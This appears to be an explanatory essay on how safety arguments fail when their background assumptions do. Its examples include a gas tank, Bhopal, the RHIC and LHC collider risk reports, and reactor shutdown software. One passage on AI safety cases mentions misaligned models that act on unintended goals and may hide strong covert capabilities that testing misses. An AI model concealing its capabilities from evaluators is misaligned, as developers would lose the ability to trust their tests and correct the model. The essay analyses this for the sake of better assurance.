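# Safety arguments whose background assumptions fail

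## What a safety argument takes for granted

A safety argument is reasoning from evidence to the claim that a system's risk is acceptably low. Engineers write such arguments for reactors, aircraft and chemical plants, and developers of advanced AI systems began writing them in about 2024. Every safety argument depends on background assumptions, which must be true for its conclusion to be supported but which the argument does not establish. Examples are that a part works as its maker described, that operators follow the manual, and that nobody is trying to break in. If one of these assumptions is false, the conclusion can be unsupported even when the reasoning is flawless.

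An imaginary steel tank holds compressed gas and can withstand a pressure of 10 bar, roughly ten times atmospheric pressure. A relief valve opens at 6 bar and can then release 50 kilograms of gas a minute. The compressor that fills the tank delivers at most 40 kilograms a minute, and a technician services the valve once a year so that it does not seize. Once the pressure reaches 6 bar, gas leaves faster than it can enter, so the pressure stops rising well short of 10 bar and the tank cannot burst.

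The engineer has a conditional guarantee, one that holds only if its background assumptions hold. The tank will not burst if the valve opens when it should, the inflow stays at or below 40 kilograms a minute, and the yearly service takes place. Suppose the owner then installs a compressor that delivers 60 kilograms a minute. The reasoning is still valid, but it no longer applies to this tank. The tank may run for years below 6 bar without needing the valve, in which case nobody learns that the guarantee no longer holds.

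The engineer wrote down those three assumptions but left out at least one more. The calculation counts only gas that arrives through the pipe, but a fire beside the tank would heat the gas already inside, raising the pressure while weakening the steel. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* describes a method for finding such gaps, which the research organisation RAND developed for US Army planners. Some assumptions are implicit from the start, while others are explicit at first and become implicit as they are absorbed into an organisation's routines. Dewar suggests giving an outsider the list of assumptions and explaining that these are all the planners could think of, because a fresh reader will often add one that seemed too obvious to write down. *Assumptions in quantitative risk assessments* points out that anyone who puts a probability on an event also relies on some belief about how the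 system works, even if they haven't stated it.

### What the assumptions are about

It helps to sort background assumptions by subject, since different people are in a position to notice when each kind fails.

- The surroundings: the tank stands clear of anything that burns.
- The specification, which is the precise statement of what a system must or must not do, against which engineers check it: "must not burst" leaves out what comes through the valve, and if the gas is poisonous, a tank that meets its specification can still kill people downwind.
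- The threat model, which is the description of which attackers or failures the engineers consider and what those can do: the tank's includes a valve that rusts shut but no employee who wedges it shut.
- The verifier, which is the program or procedure that checks whether a proof or a system meets a specification: the inspector's software for sizing valves has no mistake in its units.
- The people who operate the system: the technician services the valve each year and does not merely sign the sheet.

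A verifier should be sound, meaning that it never accepts something false. A sound verifier may still reject a good valve, which costs money but doesn't cause a tank to burst. The verifier is one part of the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for a proof about a system to hold in practice. For the tank, the trusted base also includes the pressure gauge, the steelmaker's certificate and whatever limits the compressor.

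Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, split the engineering of a critical system into eight steps, with separate places for describing the environment, analysing hazards, validating the safety requirements and verifying that the system meets them. They report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification. The failures trace back to requirements validation, the step at which engineers ask whether their safety requirements deal with all the hazards. Verification in aviation is, by their account, slow and expensive, so its record there is weak grounds for trusting it anywhere else. The record does suggest that where verification is good, requirements validation is the first place to look for failures.

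Some assumptions are false from the start. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, Leveson (2015) cites the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries, whose assumed failure rate was one in 10 million flight hours. Two failures occurred in the first 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times the assumed rate. Two events make a small sample, but the expected number at the assumed rate was about 0.005, so bad luck is a poor explanation.

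Other assumptions are true at first but later become false. Leveson's example is the chemical plant at Bhopal in India, which released toxic methyl isocyanate in 1984. The operating manual required staff to keep the storage tanks no more than half full and to refrigerate the chemical. The plant was losing money, and its owner, Union Carbide, ordered cuts. Staff stopped following the manual's limits. When they turned the refrigeration off, they also raised the temperature alarm's threshold to match, which removed the early warning. An audit two years before the disaster had recorded most of the practices that led to it, but Union Carbide never made sure that anyone corrected them. A better review before opening might have caught the battery estimate, but Bhopal needed someone to keep checking during operation, with the authority to act on what they found.

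It also matters whether anyone is trying to make an assumption fail. An engineer can estimate how often valves stick by chance by testing a few hundred of them. But a saboteur chooses which valve to jam and when, and targets the weakest of the assumptions behind the guarantee. Even a thousand tests without a failure therefore provide very little evidence about sabotage, which may need only one case that nobody tested. Engineers of critical systems have traditionally treated the two problems separately. Bloomfield and Rushby use "safety" for harm that the system does to its environment and "security" for harm that the environment does to the system, whereas AI developers tend to call both "safety".

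### How likely, and how bad

How much a doubtful assumption matters depends on how likely it is to fail and how bad things get if it does. Engineers define risk in the same way, as the severity of an event combined with its likelihood. Dewar calls an assumption "vulnerable" if events could plausibly overturn it, and "load-bearing" if the success of the plan depends heavily on it. The assumptions to worry about are those that are both vulnerable and load-bearing.

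A stronger proof does not by itself make an assumption less likely to fail, or reduce the harm if it does. Suppose a mathematician replaces the engineer's paragraph about the tank with a computer-checked proof. That removes doubt about whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the technician is just as likely to skip the service, and a burst tank would do just as much damage. The harm could even increase if the proof persuades the owner to move the control room next to the tank. Proof does help indirectly, because writing one forces people to state assumptions they had left vague, and sometimes they find a different argument that needs fewer of them. For example, an engineer who fits a valve large enough for any flow the inlet pipe can physically carry no longer has to assume anything about the compressor.

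The two quantities change only if someone changes the plant or how people run it. Dewar calls an action that helps an assumption hold a shaping action, and one that prepares for its failure a hedging action. Someone with an unreliable car and an important dinner to get to can shape by having the car repaired beforehand and hedge by arranging to borrow the neighbour's. For the tank, having a second technician countersign the service record is a shaping action, because it makes a skipped service less likely. A blast wall is a hedging action, because it limits the damage if the valve fails but doesn't make the valve more reliable.

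Whether to put numbers on any of this is disputed. Leveson would rather not. She lists major accidents, including Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, in systems for which earlier calculations had put the probability of an accident at one in a billion or less. The list can't show how often such calculations are wrong, because it leaves out systems that never failed, but it is reason enough not to accept the figures uncritically. She instead asks only whether an assumption could fail within the system's lifetime. If it could, it stays on the list of things to watch, though it does not necessarily require costly protection.

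In *An extended method for evaluating assumptions deviations in quantitative risk assessment*, Bani-Mustafa, Flage and colleagues ask experts how likely an assumption is to be off, by how much, and how good the knowledge behind those answers is. They then compare the expected error with the error the decision could tolerate. Suppose a safety argument assumes that a compressor feeds a tank 40 kilograms a minute, and the tank's valve can handle 50. The margin is 25%. If the experts think the compressor delivers 46, the assumption is off by 15% and the tank is still safe, but if they think it delivers 60, the assumption is off by 50% and the safety guarantee no longer holds.

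Unlike Leveson's yes-or-no question, this helps in deciding where to spend money. But the method covers only assumptions that change a number in the risk model. It would miss the fire beside the tank, which has no number in the model, while someone asking "could this happen?" might catch it.

### Several layers, and one fault that defeats them

Engineers usually guard against the failure of one safeguard by adding a second. They rate a protection system by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when it is needed. Suppose the tank's valve sticks on one in every 100 occasions when the pressure reaches 6 bar, and the owner fits a second valve of the same kind. If the two fail independently, both stick on one in 10,000 such occasions. Using several layers of protection, so that harm requires all of them to fail, is called defence in depth.

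The arithmetic assumes that the valves fail independently, and that background assumption is often a bad one. Both valves came from the same factory, the same technician greases them, and both release gas through the same vent, which can ice up. A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several safeguards, or spoils several tests, at once. If a tenth of each valve's failures come from causes that disable both, the pair fails slightly more often than once in 1,000 occasions, which is more than ten times the rate the owner calculated. A third identical valve would hardly lower that rate, so a better addition would be a different device with its own outlet, such as a thin metal disc that tears open at 8 bar.

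Two of Leveson's cases show how such an assumption survives in practice. The blowout preventer on the Macondo oil well, which failed in the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, had redundant units, but its design allowed a single cause to make them fail together. The industry widely believed that blowout preventers never failed, although ineffective ones had already contributed to several serious accidents. Years before Challenger's fatal flight, engineers' tests had shown that the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints, did not back each other up, but nobody updated the database at the centre that made the launch decision.

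The assumption that the valves fail independently is even harder to justify when someone may attack the system. A saboteur who knows about both valves will block both. The one-in-100 figures describe chance failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured, written safety argument, with its evidence, for a stated system, use and setting. It starts with a main claim, for example that this tank, filled with this gas at this site, will not burst. The argument breaks that claim into smaller ones (the valve opens at 6 bar, the inflow stays below what the valve can release, the service takes place) and gives the reasons they are enough together. Evidence then supports each smaller claim, such as bench tests, the compressor's data sheet and the service log.

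Laying the case out this way lets a reviewer challenge specific parts of it. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or a step in the argument. "The bench tests used clean air, but the gas in the tank leaves a sticky deposit" is a defeater, while "valves sometimes fail" is too vague to act on. The engineers may respond to a defeater by running new tests or changing the design. Residual doubt is the doubt that remains after review and that the people responsible knowingly accept.

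The practice of writing safety cases grew out of British accidents. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates it to 1965, when the UK nuclear industry adopted it in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. The idea was that a regulator should set the goal and leave the operator to show how to meet it, because fixed rules lag behind changing technology. Early safety cases were long narratives. Explicit arguments came in the late 1970s, when British engineers working on the case for an American reactor design found no good way to fit in its computer-based shutdown system.

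Safety cases are widely used, but it is less clear how well they work. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, a review drew attention to how a safety case can degenerate into paperwork. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but concede that industries adopt them because they look sensible, not because conclusive evidence shows that they prevent accidents.

AI developers came to safety cases through their own safety policies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recounts that several of them have published frameworks since 2023 describing how they plan to evaluate and control their most advanced models. In 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research agenda, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written them into their frameworks. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think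 that safety cases lost much when AI developers borrowed them. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to deploy because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, with testing as one step among many. The typical AI safety case comes at the end and rests on the developer having looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. It depends heavily on the assumption that the tests would have revealed the danger. In the developers' defence, they have less to work with than engine makers do. Bloomfield and Rushby note that nobody understands in detail how a learned model works, and that the maker of a general-purpose model usually does not know where customers will use it.

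Some developers now state such assumptions in the safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, presents its argument about misaligned models (models that act on goals their developers did not intend) as a series of numbered claims. One is "Threat modeling is sufficient". Another is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, though the report lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

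## The collider safety reports and the chance that an argument is wrong

The safety arguments for two particle colliders give an extremely low probability that either will destroy the Earth. A collider accelerates particles to nearly the speed of light and smashes them together so that physicists can study what comes out. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, began running in 2000 and collides gold nuclei. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, began running in 2008 and collides mostly protons, at far higher energies.

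Public worry about RHIC arose partly from the physicist Frank Wilczek's attempt to reassure people who asked in 1999 whether the machine might create black holes. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that Wilczek also mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that it might produce a new form of matter called strangelets. He thought a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but the press took up the question, and he and three other physicists reviewed the dangers.

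In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues examined three ways a collision might start a catastrophe. One was a black hole that swallows the planet, which they dismissed because gravity in a RHIC collision would be at most 10⁻²² times as strong as the nuclear force. Another was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest-energy state, and if it isn't, a violent enough disturbance might tip a small region into a lower one. The resulting bubble would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

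Jaffe and colleagues gave most attention to strange matter. Ordinary nuclei consist of up and down quarks, while strange matter would also contain strange quarks. A strangelet is a small lump of strange matter. It could consume the Earth only if four things were true: strange matter is stable in bulk, small lumps of it last long enough to do harm, a collision can make such a lump, and the lump has a negative charge, so that it attracts nuclei and converts them. They gave reasons to think each of these unlikely.

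### The cosmic-ray argument

Physicists also had evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking planets and stars for billions of years, some with more energy than any collider can supply. If such collisions were dangerous, the damage should be visible. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that iron nuclei have hit iron nuclei on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times at the energies of an older Brookhaven machine, without destroying the Moon. For vacuum decay, they counted about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. RHIC would add 2 × 10¹¹. Dividing the second number by the first gives a probability of at most 2 × 10⁻³⁶ that RHIC would trigger a decay.

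CERN's reviewers, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), later argued in the same way in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*. They calculated that cosmic rays have already caused as many comparable collisions as about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth, and as many as 10³¹ programmes across the visible universe. They also argued that the LHC was less likely than RHIC to make strangelets, because its collisions are at least as hot and leave fewer nucleons in a given volume, and they compared the chance of making one to that of producing an ice cube in a furnace.

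The cosmic-ray argument is weakest where it assumes that natural collisions resemble artificial ones. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) noted that a cosmic ray hits a stationary Moon, so any strangelet it produces would fly onward at nearly the speed of light and probably break up before it could do harm. RHIC's beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up in newly forming stars and blow them up, so the observed rate of exploding stars limits how often this can happen. From this they derived a bound of about two in a billion on the risk of disaster for each year of running, and concluded that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years".

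That conclusion does not follow. If the yearly risk were as high as the bound allows, 500 million years of running would be more likely than not to destroy the Earth. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out this mistake and a worse one, which was that the first version of the RHIC report described a bound of roughly one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and colleagues withdrew the remark. They also conceded that all the cosmic-ray bounds could fail under sufficiently unlikely assumptions about strangelets, and said that their case rested mainly on theory.

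Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, played devil's advocate and described two ways those assumptions could fail. If strangelets decay after, say, one second, those made in space would be gone long before they reached a star, while one made at RHIC would have ample time to start absorbing the matter around it. Or if collisions of gold with gold produce strangelets and collisions involving iron do not, the Moon's survival is no evidence of safety. Kent did not think either likely. But a bound of one in a billion requires at least that much confidence in every hypothesis behind it, and neither group of physicists had tried to show that they had it.

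### Adding the chance of error

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, expressed this complaint as a formula. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument is sound. A safety report provides P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound, but the public wants to know P(X), the overall probability of catastrophe.

The argument is either sound or unsound, so P(X) is the probability that X happens and the argument is sound, plus the probability that X happens and the argument is unsound. The probability that two things are both true equals the probability of one of them multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Therefore:

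P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid to a reader, who gives it a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. The reader puts the probability of catastrophe at only one in 1,000 even if the argument is flawed. The first term of the formula is then just under one in a billion, and the second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

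Even if the physicists lowered their figure to one in a trillion, or showed that their assumptions made catastrophe impossible, the total probability would still be about one in a million. CERN published no probability of a black-hole disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at a conference of figures below 10⁻⁴⁰. The overall probability could be that low only if the second term were also below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even a reader who gave the argument only a one in a billion chance of being wrong would then need P(X|not A) to be below 10⁻³¹.

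The correction matters only when the reported probability is very low. If a report gives a 10% chance of disaster, adding one in a million makes no practical difference. The stakes must also be high, since a one in a million chance of a house fire isn't worth recalculating.

### How often arguments fail

To make P(A) easier to estimate, Ord and colleagues split an argument into a theory, a model and a calculation. In predicting whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity. The model applies it to particular bodies with measured positions and speeds, and leaves out whatever the astronomers think they can ignore. The calculation works out the answer. The theory and the model need only be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question, but the calculation has to be correct. Writing T, M and C for these three conditions, and assuming that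 slips in calculation have nothing to do with the quality of the theory or model, they get:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

Serious work has failed through errors in theory, in modelling and in calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was incomplete when he estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years from the rate at which it loses heat, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay supplies more. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, which the United States tested in 1954, understood the relevant physics but left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

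The LHC has also had a far more ordinary model failure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) describes a 2008 accident in which helium escaped into the insulation around the magnets at about ten times the flow that the risk analysis had treated as the credible maximum. The case is similar to that of the gas tank whose owner installs a bigger compressor. CERN responded by extending its pressure-relief capacity, but there would be no chance to correct a model after an accident that destroyed the planet.

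Error rates are harder to find than examples of errors. Ord and colleagues start with retractions, the formal withdrawals of published papers. About six in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database had been retracted, but a statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 100 and 1,000 in 100,000 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1–2% of drug administrations, even though a patient's life may depend on it. Ord and colleagues guess that risk analysts do better, and settle on one error per 1,000 simple calculations.

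None of this evidence comes from physicists checking a safety report, so it supports a rough order-of-magnitude estimate at best. Many errors are also harmless, such as a misplaced decimal in a footnote that doesn't affect the paper's conclusion. A reader who counts such errors will get a higher P(not A), but should then use a lower P(X|not A), because most of the arguments counted as unsound will still have reached the right answer. Combining an error rate that includes trivial slips with the danger that follows from fundamental mistakes would exaggerate the risk.

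### RHIC's thirty steps

Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument from exploding stars. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or about 0.3%. That is more than a million times the bound the argument was meant to establish, which was two in a billion a year.

The RHIC case also contained an actual flaw. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Even if vacuum decay typically sterilised a region of the universe every 10,000 years, anyone still alive would see no such event in their own past. The flaw matters most for vacuum decay, because a bubble expanding at the speed of light destroys observers at the moment they could first see it. For strangelets, astronomers can check whether other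 planets and very old stars have survived, since their destruction would not necessarily have harmed us. The RHIC report's figure for vacuum decay, 2 × 10⁻³⁶, was therefore both its smallest number and the one most vulnerable to this flaw.

Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument by using the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is late for a habitable planet. If vacuum decay were frequent, few regions would last long enough to contain late planets, and nearly all observers would live on early ones. That we live on a late one suggests that such catastrophes strike a given place at most about once in a billion years. According to the RHIC report, natural collisions would trigger disasters at least 1,000 times as often as colliders do. Tegmark and Bostrom combined these figures to estimate that the annual risk from accelerators is at most 10⁻¹².

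By then, RHIC had been running for five years with a flawed argument for its safety, as Ord and colleagues stress. They don't mention that the repair was also faulty. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent showed that the original version applied the reasoning about formation dates to every kind of catastrophe, including asteroid impacts, which can't destroy a planet before it forms. Tegmark and Bostrom revised the paper to use formation dates only where other evidence was lacking, and thanked Kent among others for spotting loopholes. They kept the factor of 1,000, although Kent objects that the RHIC report's most conservative assumptions support only a factor of ten. Kent's own 2003 paper misstated one of the RHIC bounds by a factor of two, which Kent corrected in 2015. Given this many mistakes by careful people on one topic, an error rate of one in 1,000 for a whole argument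 looks low.

### A limit for the LHC

For the LHC, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from the risk society might accept. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive, so the expected number of deaths is at least 6.5 billion × P(X). If the acceptable limit is 1,000 expected deaths, P(X) can be at most 1,000 divided by 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The second term of the formula, P(X|not A) × P(not A), is no larger than P(X), so it must also stay within that limit.

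They then assumed that the LHC argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being unsound, which they considered generous. P(X|not A) then has to be below 0.15%. They saw no basis for such confidence without a further argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final safety assessment.

The limit of 1,000 is illustrative and lenient. The main bound of Dar and colleagues allows 120 expected deaths over ten years, and Kent doubts that RHIC would have received permission if it had been certain to kill that many people. Kent compared the case with British rules on radioactive waste and arrived at a maximum risk of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, without counting future generations. If the argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being unsound, P(X|not A) would then have to be below one in 100 billion.

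### Three arguments, each for the failure of the last

The LHC's defenders examined what would happen if one of their assumptions failed, which was a better answer than a lower estimate of the risk. In some theories, extra dimensions of space make gravity strong at very short distances, and the LHC might then produce microscopic black holes. Physicists expected these to evaporate at once by emitting Hawking radiation, but nobody had observed that radiation directly. According to Physics World, Steven Giddings had suggested in 2002 that the RHIC report's argument about black holes might not always apply. He later worked with Mangano on what would happen if the black holes did not evaporate.

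Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, begin with the reasons to expect a black hole made in a collider to evaporate. One is Hawking's calculation. Another is the general principle of quantum mechanics that an object decays unless some conserved quantity prevents it. A black hole made from colliding particles would have no conserved quantity that ordinary particles lack, so it should decay almost immediately.

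If black holes made in a collider were stable instead of decaying as expected, most would carry an electric charge, because they would form from charged quarks. Charged objects lose energy as they pass through matter, so any such black holes produced by cosmic rays would stop inside the Earth or, if heavier, the Sun. Both have lasted for billions of years, so charged black holes are either harmless or do not exist.

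If the black holes are stable and also shed their charge, those made by cosmic rays would fly straight through the Earth and the Sun, whose survival would no longer be evidence of safety. Some made by the LHC, however, might be slow enough for the Earth to capture. Giddings and Mangano therefore calculated how fast a captured black hole could grow, which depends on the distance beyond which gravity returns to its familiar strength. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, the black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the solar system has left. If it is greater, growth could be fast, and in one version the Earth might last only tens of thousands of years. But white dwarfs, the dense remains of dead stars, can stop even neutral black holes, and in these fast-growth versions cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see. The white dwarfs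 rule out every distance above about 1.5 nanometres, so the two arguments together cover every possible distance. Wherever a quantity was uncertain, Giddings and Mangano assumed the worst case, with the fastest growth in the Earth and the slowest in a star.

A disaster now requires the decay argument, the charge argument and the star argument all to be wrong. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of failing, independently, all three would fail once in a billion cases. The LHC would then meet the limit of 1,000 expected deaths even if disaster were certain whenever they failed. But if each of the other two had a one in ten chance of failing once the decay argument had failed, all three would fail once in 100,000 cases, and P(X|not A) would have to be below about 1.5% to meet the limit. Whether the LHC meets it therefore depends heavily on how the failures are related.

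Black holes would lose their charge through a quantum process that rests on principles like those behind Hawking radiation. If physicists are wrong that black holes evaporate, they are probably also wrong that black holes discharge. The black holes would then stay charged, and the charge argument would hold. In this respect, the cause that disables one safeguard tends to keep the next one working, unlike ice that blocks two relief valves together. Giddings and Mangano concede that the link is not certain, since discharge takes place outside the black hole's horizon and Hawking radiation involves the horizon itself. The star argument adds a different kind of protection because it relies on how gravity and ordinary matter behave at distances much larger than the black hole.

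The charge argument and the star argument could fail together, because the same two people did the calculations for both and a wrong belief about cosmic rays could damage both. Kent had warned in the RHIC debate that theoretical arguments and empirical bounds are not independent, because the bounds rely on theory too. The official LHC review is also not a second opinion on black holes. Ellis and colleagues took that part of their case from Giddings and Mangano, Mangano co-wrote both papers, and four of the review's five authors worked at CERN.

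Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations independently, and that a "red" team try to demonstrate a danger while a "blue" team assesses the risk. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) later did something close to a repetition for black holes in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, which analyses a proposed machine with about seven times the LHC's energy. They used an improved method to estimate how many black holes the Earth would capture and considered new ways they might form naturally.

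### Objections to the method

Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, doubt about an argument can lower the estimated risk as easily as raise it. But if a report's figure is one in a billion, almost any other value for P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the argument is wrong, is higher.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows P(X|not A). The flaw Tegmark and Bostrom found gave nobody a reason to think strangelets more likely, because a broken argument for safety is not evidence of danger. Jaffe and colleagues had said much the same about the loopholes in their cosmic-ray bounds. A physicist might therefore put P(X|not A) far below 0.15%, because a strangelet disaster still needs four unlikely things to be true. That is reasonable if A stands only for the cosmic-ray argument. But if A already includes the theoretical reasons for thinking those four things unlikely, then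 "not A" covers the cases in which those reasons are mistaken, and the physicist cannot use them again to justify a low P(X|not A).

Even then the number is a matter of judgement. *More LHC Philosophy, This Time with Demons*, a 2008 blog post, accepts that estimates based on known physics are the wrong kind for an experiment meant to go beyond it, but adds that the right kind is unclear. Asking experts has not produced much so far. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, a 2025 survey, asked specialists how likely it is that our vacuum could decay and that technology could trigger the decay. Of the 105 researchers its organisers identified, 20 replied, and the organisers say the findings have no bearing on the safety of any collider. Engineers who assess reactor shutdown software have developed more cautious ways of estimating this kind of doubt.

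Critics also say that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects pencils with the end of the world, so *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause it, and the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the same objection in the case of AI by noting that the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny, but that answer does not work for colliders. Crease (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, complains that people who invoke unknown dangers to close colliders do science a disservice. The complaint is fair against someone who names no mechanism, but strangelets and stable black holes are specific enough for physicists to calculate their effects. The pencil reply also limits the method, because at probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁵ the unknown benefits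 of running a collider may matter as much as the unknown dangers. Kent allows that a collider might lead to an unforeseen discovery that saves many lives, and that the chance of this need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵.

Ord and colleagues may also have made a mistake, so their method applies to their own argument. They suppose, pessimistically, that there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value. In their example, the estimate then becomes 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in 10 million, which is still 100 times the reported figure.

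One could doubt that estimate, and then doubt any estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails* (2019) examines such a regress for the bell curve and finds that layers of uncertainty about its width make extreme events more likely. A bell-shaped quantity exceeds its average by more than five standard deviations about once in 3.5 million cases. If the true standard deviation is equally likely to be 25% larger or smaller than the estimate, the chance of exceeding the same threshold rises to about one in 63,000, because a wider curve adds far more risk at the extremes than a narrower one removes.

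## Reactor shutdown software and cautious estimates of doubt

The formula from the collider debate requires the probability of disaster if the safety argument is wrong, which nobody could supply. Engineers who assess nuclear reactor shutdown systems have the same problem, and often make the worst-case assumption that the system is certain to fail if the argument is wrong. This is workable because a shutdown system typically needs a failure probability of around one in 1,000, not one in a billion.

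Much of this work grew out of Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor on the east coast of England that started up in 1995. If the temperature, pressure or some other measurement goes out of range, a protection system has to shut the reactor down. Sizewell B has two such systems, and either can shut the reactor down on its own. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes both. The primary system runs on about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it also tests its own hardware. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less, and needs no software.

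Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of mistakes, so the assessors gave the software a probability of failure on demand. They later had to raise that figure tenfold because of doubts about the quality of the development process, according to Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) in *Confidence*. The software's final requirement was one in 1,000, which implies a first claim of about one in 10,000. The target for the hard-wired system was one in 10,000, according to Salako and Zhao (2022) in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*.

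Like the gas tank's two valves, the two systems may not fail independently, so the chance that both fail on the same demand may not be one in 10 million, the product of their final figures. A minister told Parliament that the computer system would protect against all faults and the other system only against the "less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989), so the reactor relies on software alone for the rarest faults.

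### Counting every doubt as a failure

An assessor might be willing to say "I am 99% confident that this software fails less than once in 10,000 demands", and nothing more detailed than that. Bloomfield and colleagues worked out what such a statement is worth. Let y be the claimed failure probability and x the assessor's doubt, meaning the probability that the true figure is worse than y. Many different sets of beliefs fit the statement. The worst of them is that the software fails as often as the claim allows if the claim is true, and every time if it is false. The chance of failure on the next demand is then:

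(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

This is the collider formula with the unknown probability set to 1. For the assessor above, x is 0.01 and y is 0.0001, so the chance of failure is at most 0.0101, or about one in 100, and nearly all of that comes from the 1% doubt.

Suppose the requirement is one in 1,000. Assessors have argued in real safety cases that strong evidence for one in 10,000 makes them effectively certain of one in 1,000. Setting x + y − xy to 0.001 and y to 0.0001 gives a doubt x of about 0.0009, so the assessor needs 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim. An even stronger claim hardly reduces the confidence needed, because even a claim that the software can never fail would need 99.9%. If the requirement were one in 100,000, the assessor would need more than 99.999%. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that a real expert would express such confidence, or that anyone would believe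 it.

The bound is this severe because it assumes that software which misses its claim fails on every demand. If the assessor could show that the claim of one in 10,000 was wrong by at most a factor of 100, the software would fail once in 100 demands at worst, and about 91% confidence in the claim would be enough. Bloomfield and colleagues mention this option but consider it harder to defend, because the assessor would need evidence about how badly the software behaves when the main argument for it has already failed.

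Experts' actual judgements show a milder version of the effect. Bloomfield and colleagues described a nuclear protection function to 12 specialists and asked how often it would fail. Three had serious doubts and gave it a very high failure rate. The group was about 90% confident that the system would fail less than once in 100 demands, yet averaging over their beliefs gave a failure probability of one in 100. A failure probability can't go below zero but can be far worse than expected, so a small chance of a very bad figure pulls the average up. This gives some support to the assessors' habit of crediting a system with a figure ten times worse than the evidence suggests, as they did at Sizewell B.

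### A backup that might be perfect

A second protection system should reduce the confidence needed in the first. With two ordinary programs it is hard to say by how much, because experiments have shown that separately written programs cannot be relied on to fail independently. Some demands are harder than others, so if one program fails, the demand was probably a hard one and the other program is more likely to fail too.

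Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem when one of the two systems, the backup, is so simple that it is "possibly perfect", meaning that it might never fail dangerously however long it runs. The assessor then estimates the probability that the backup is imperfect instead of how often it fails.

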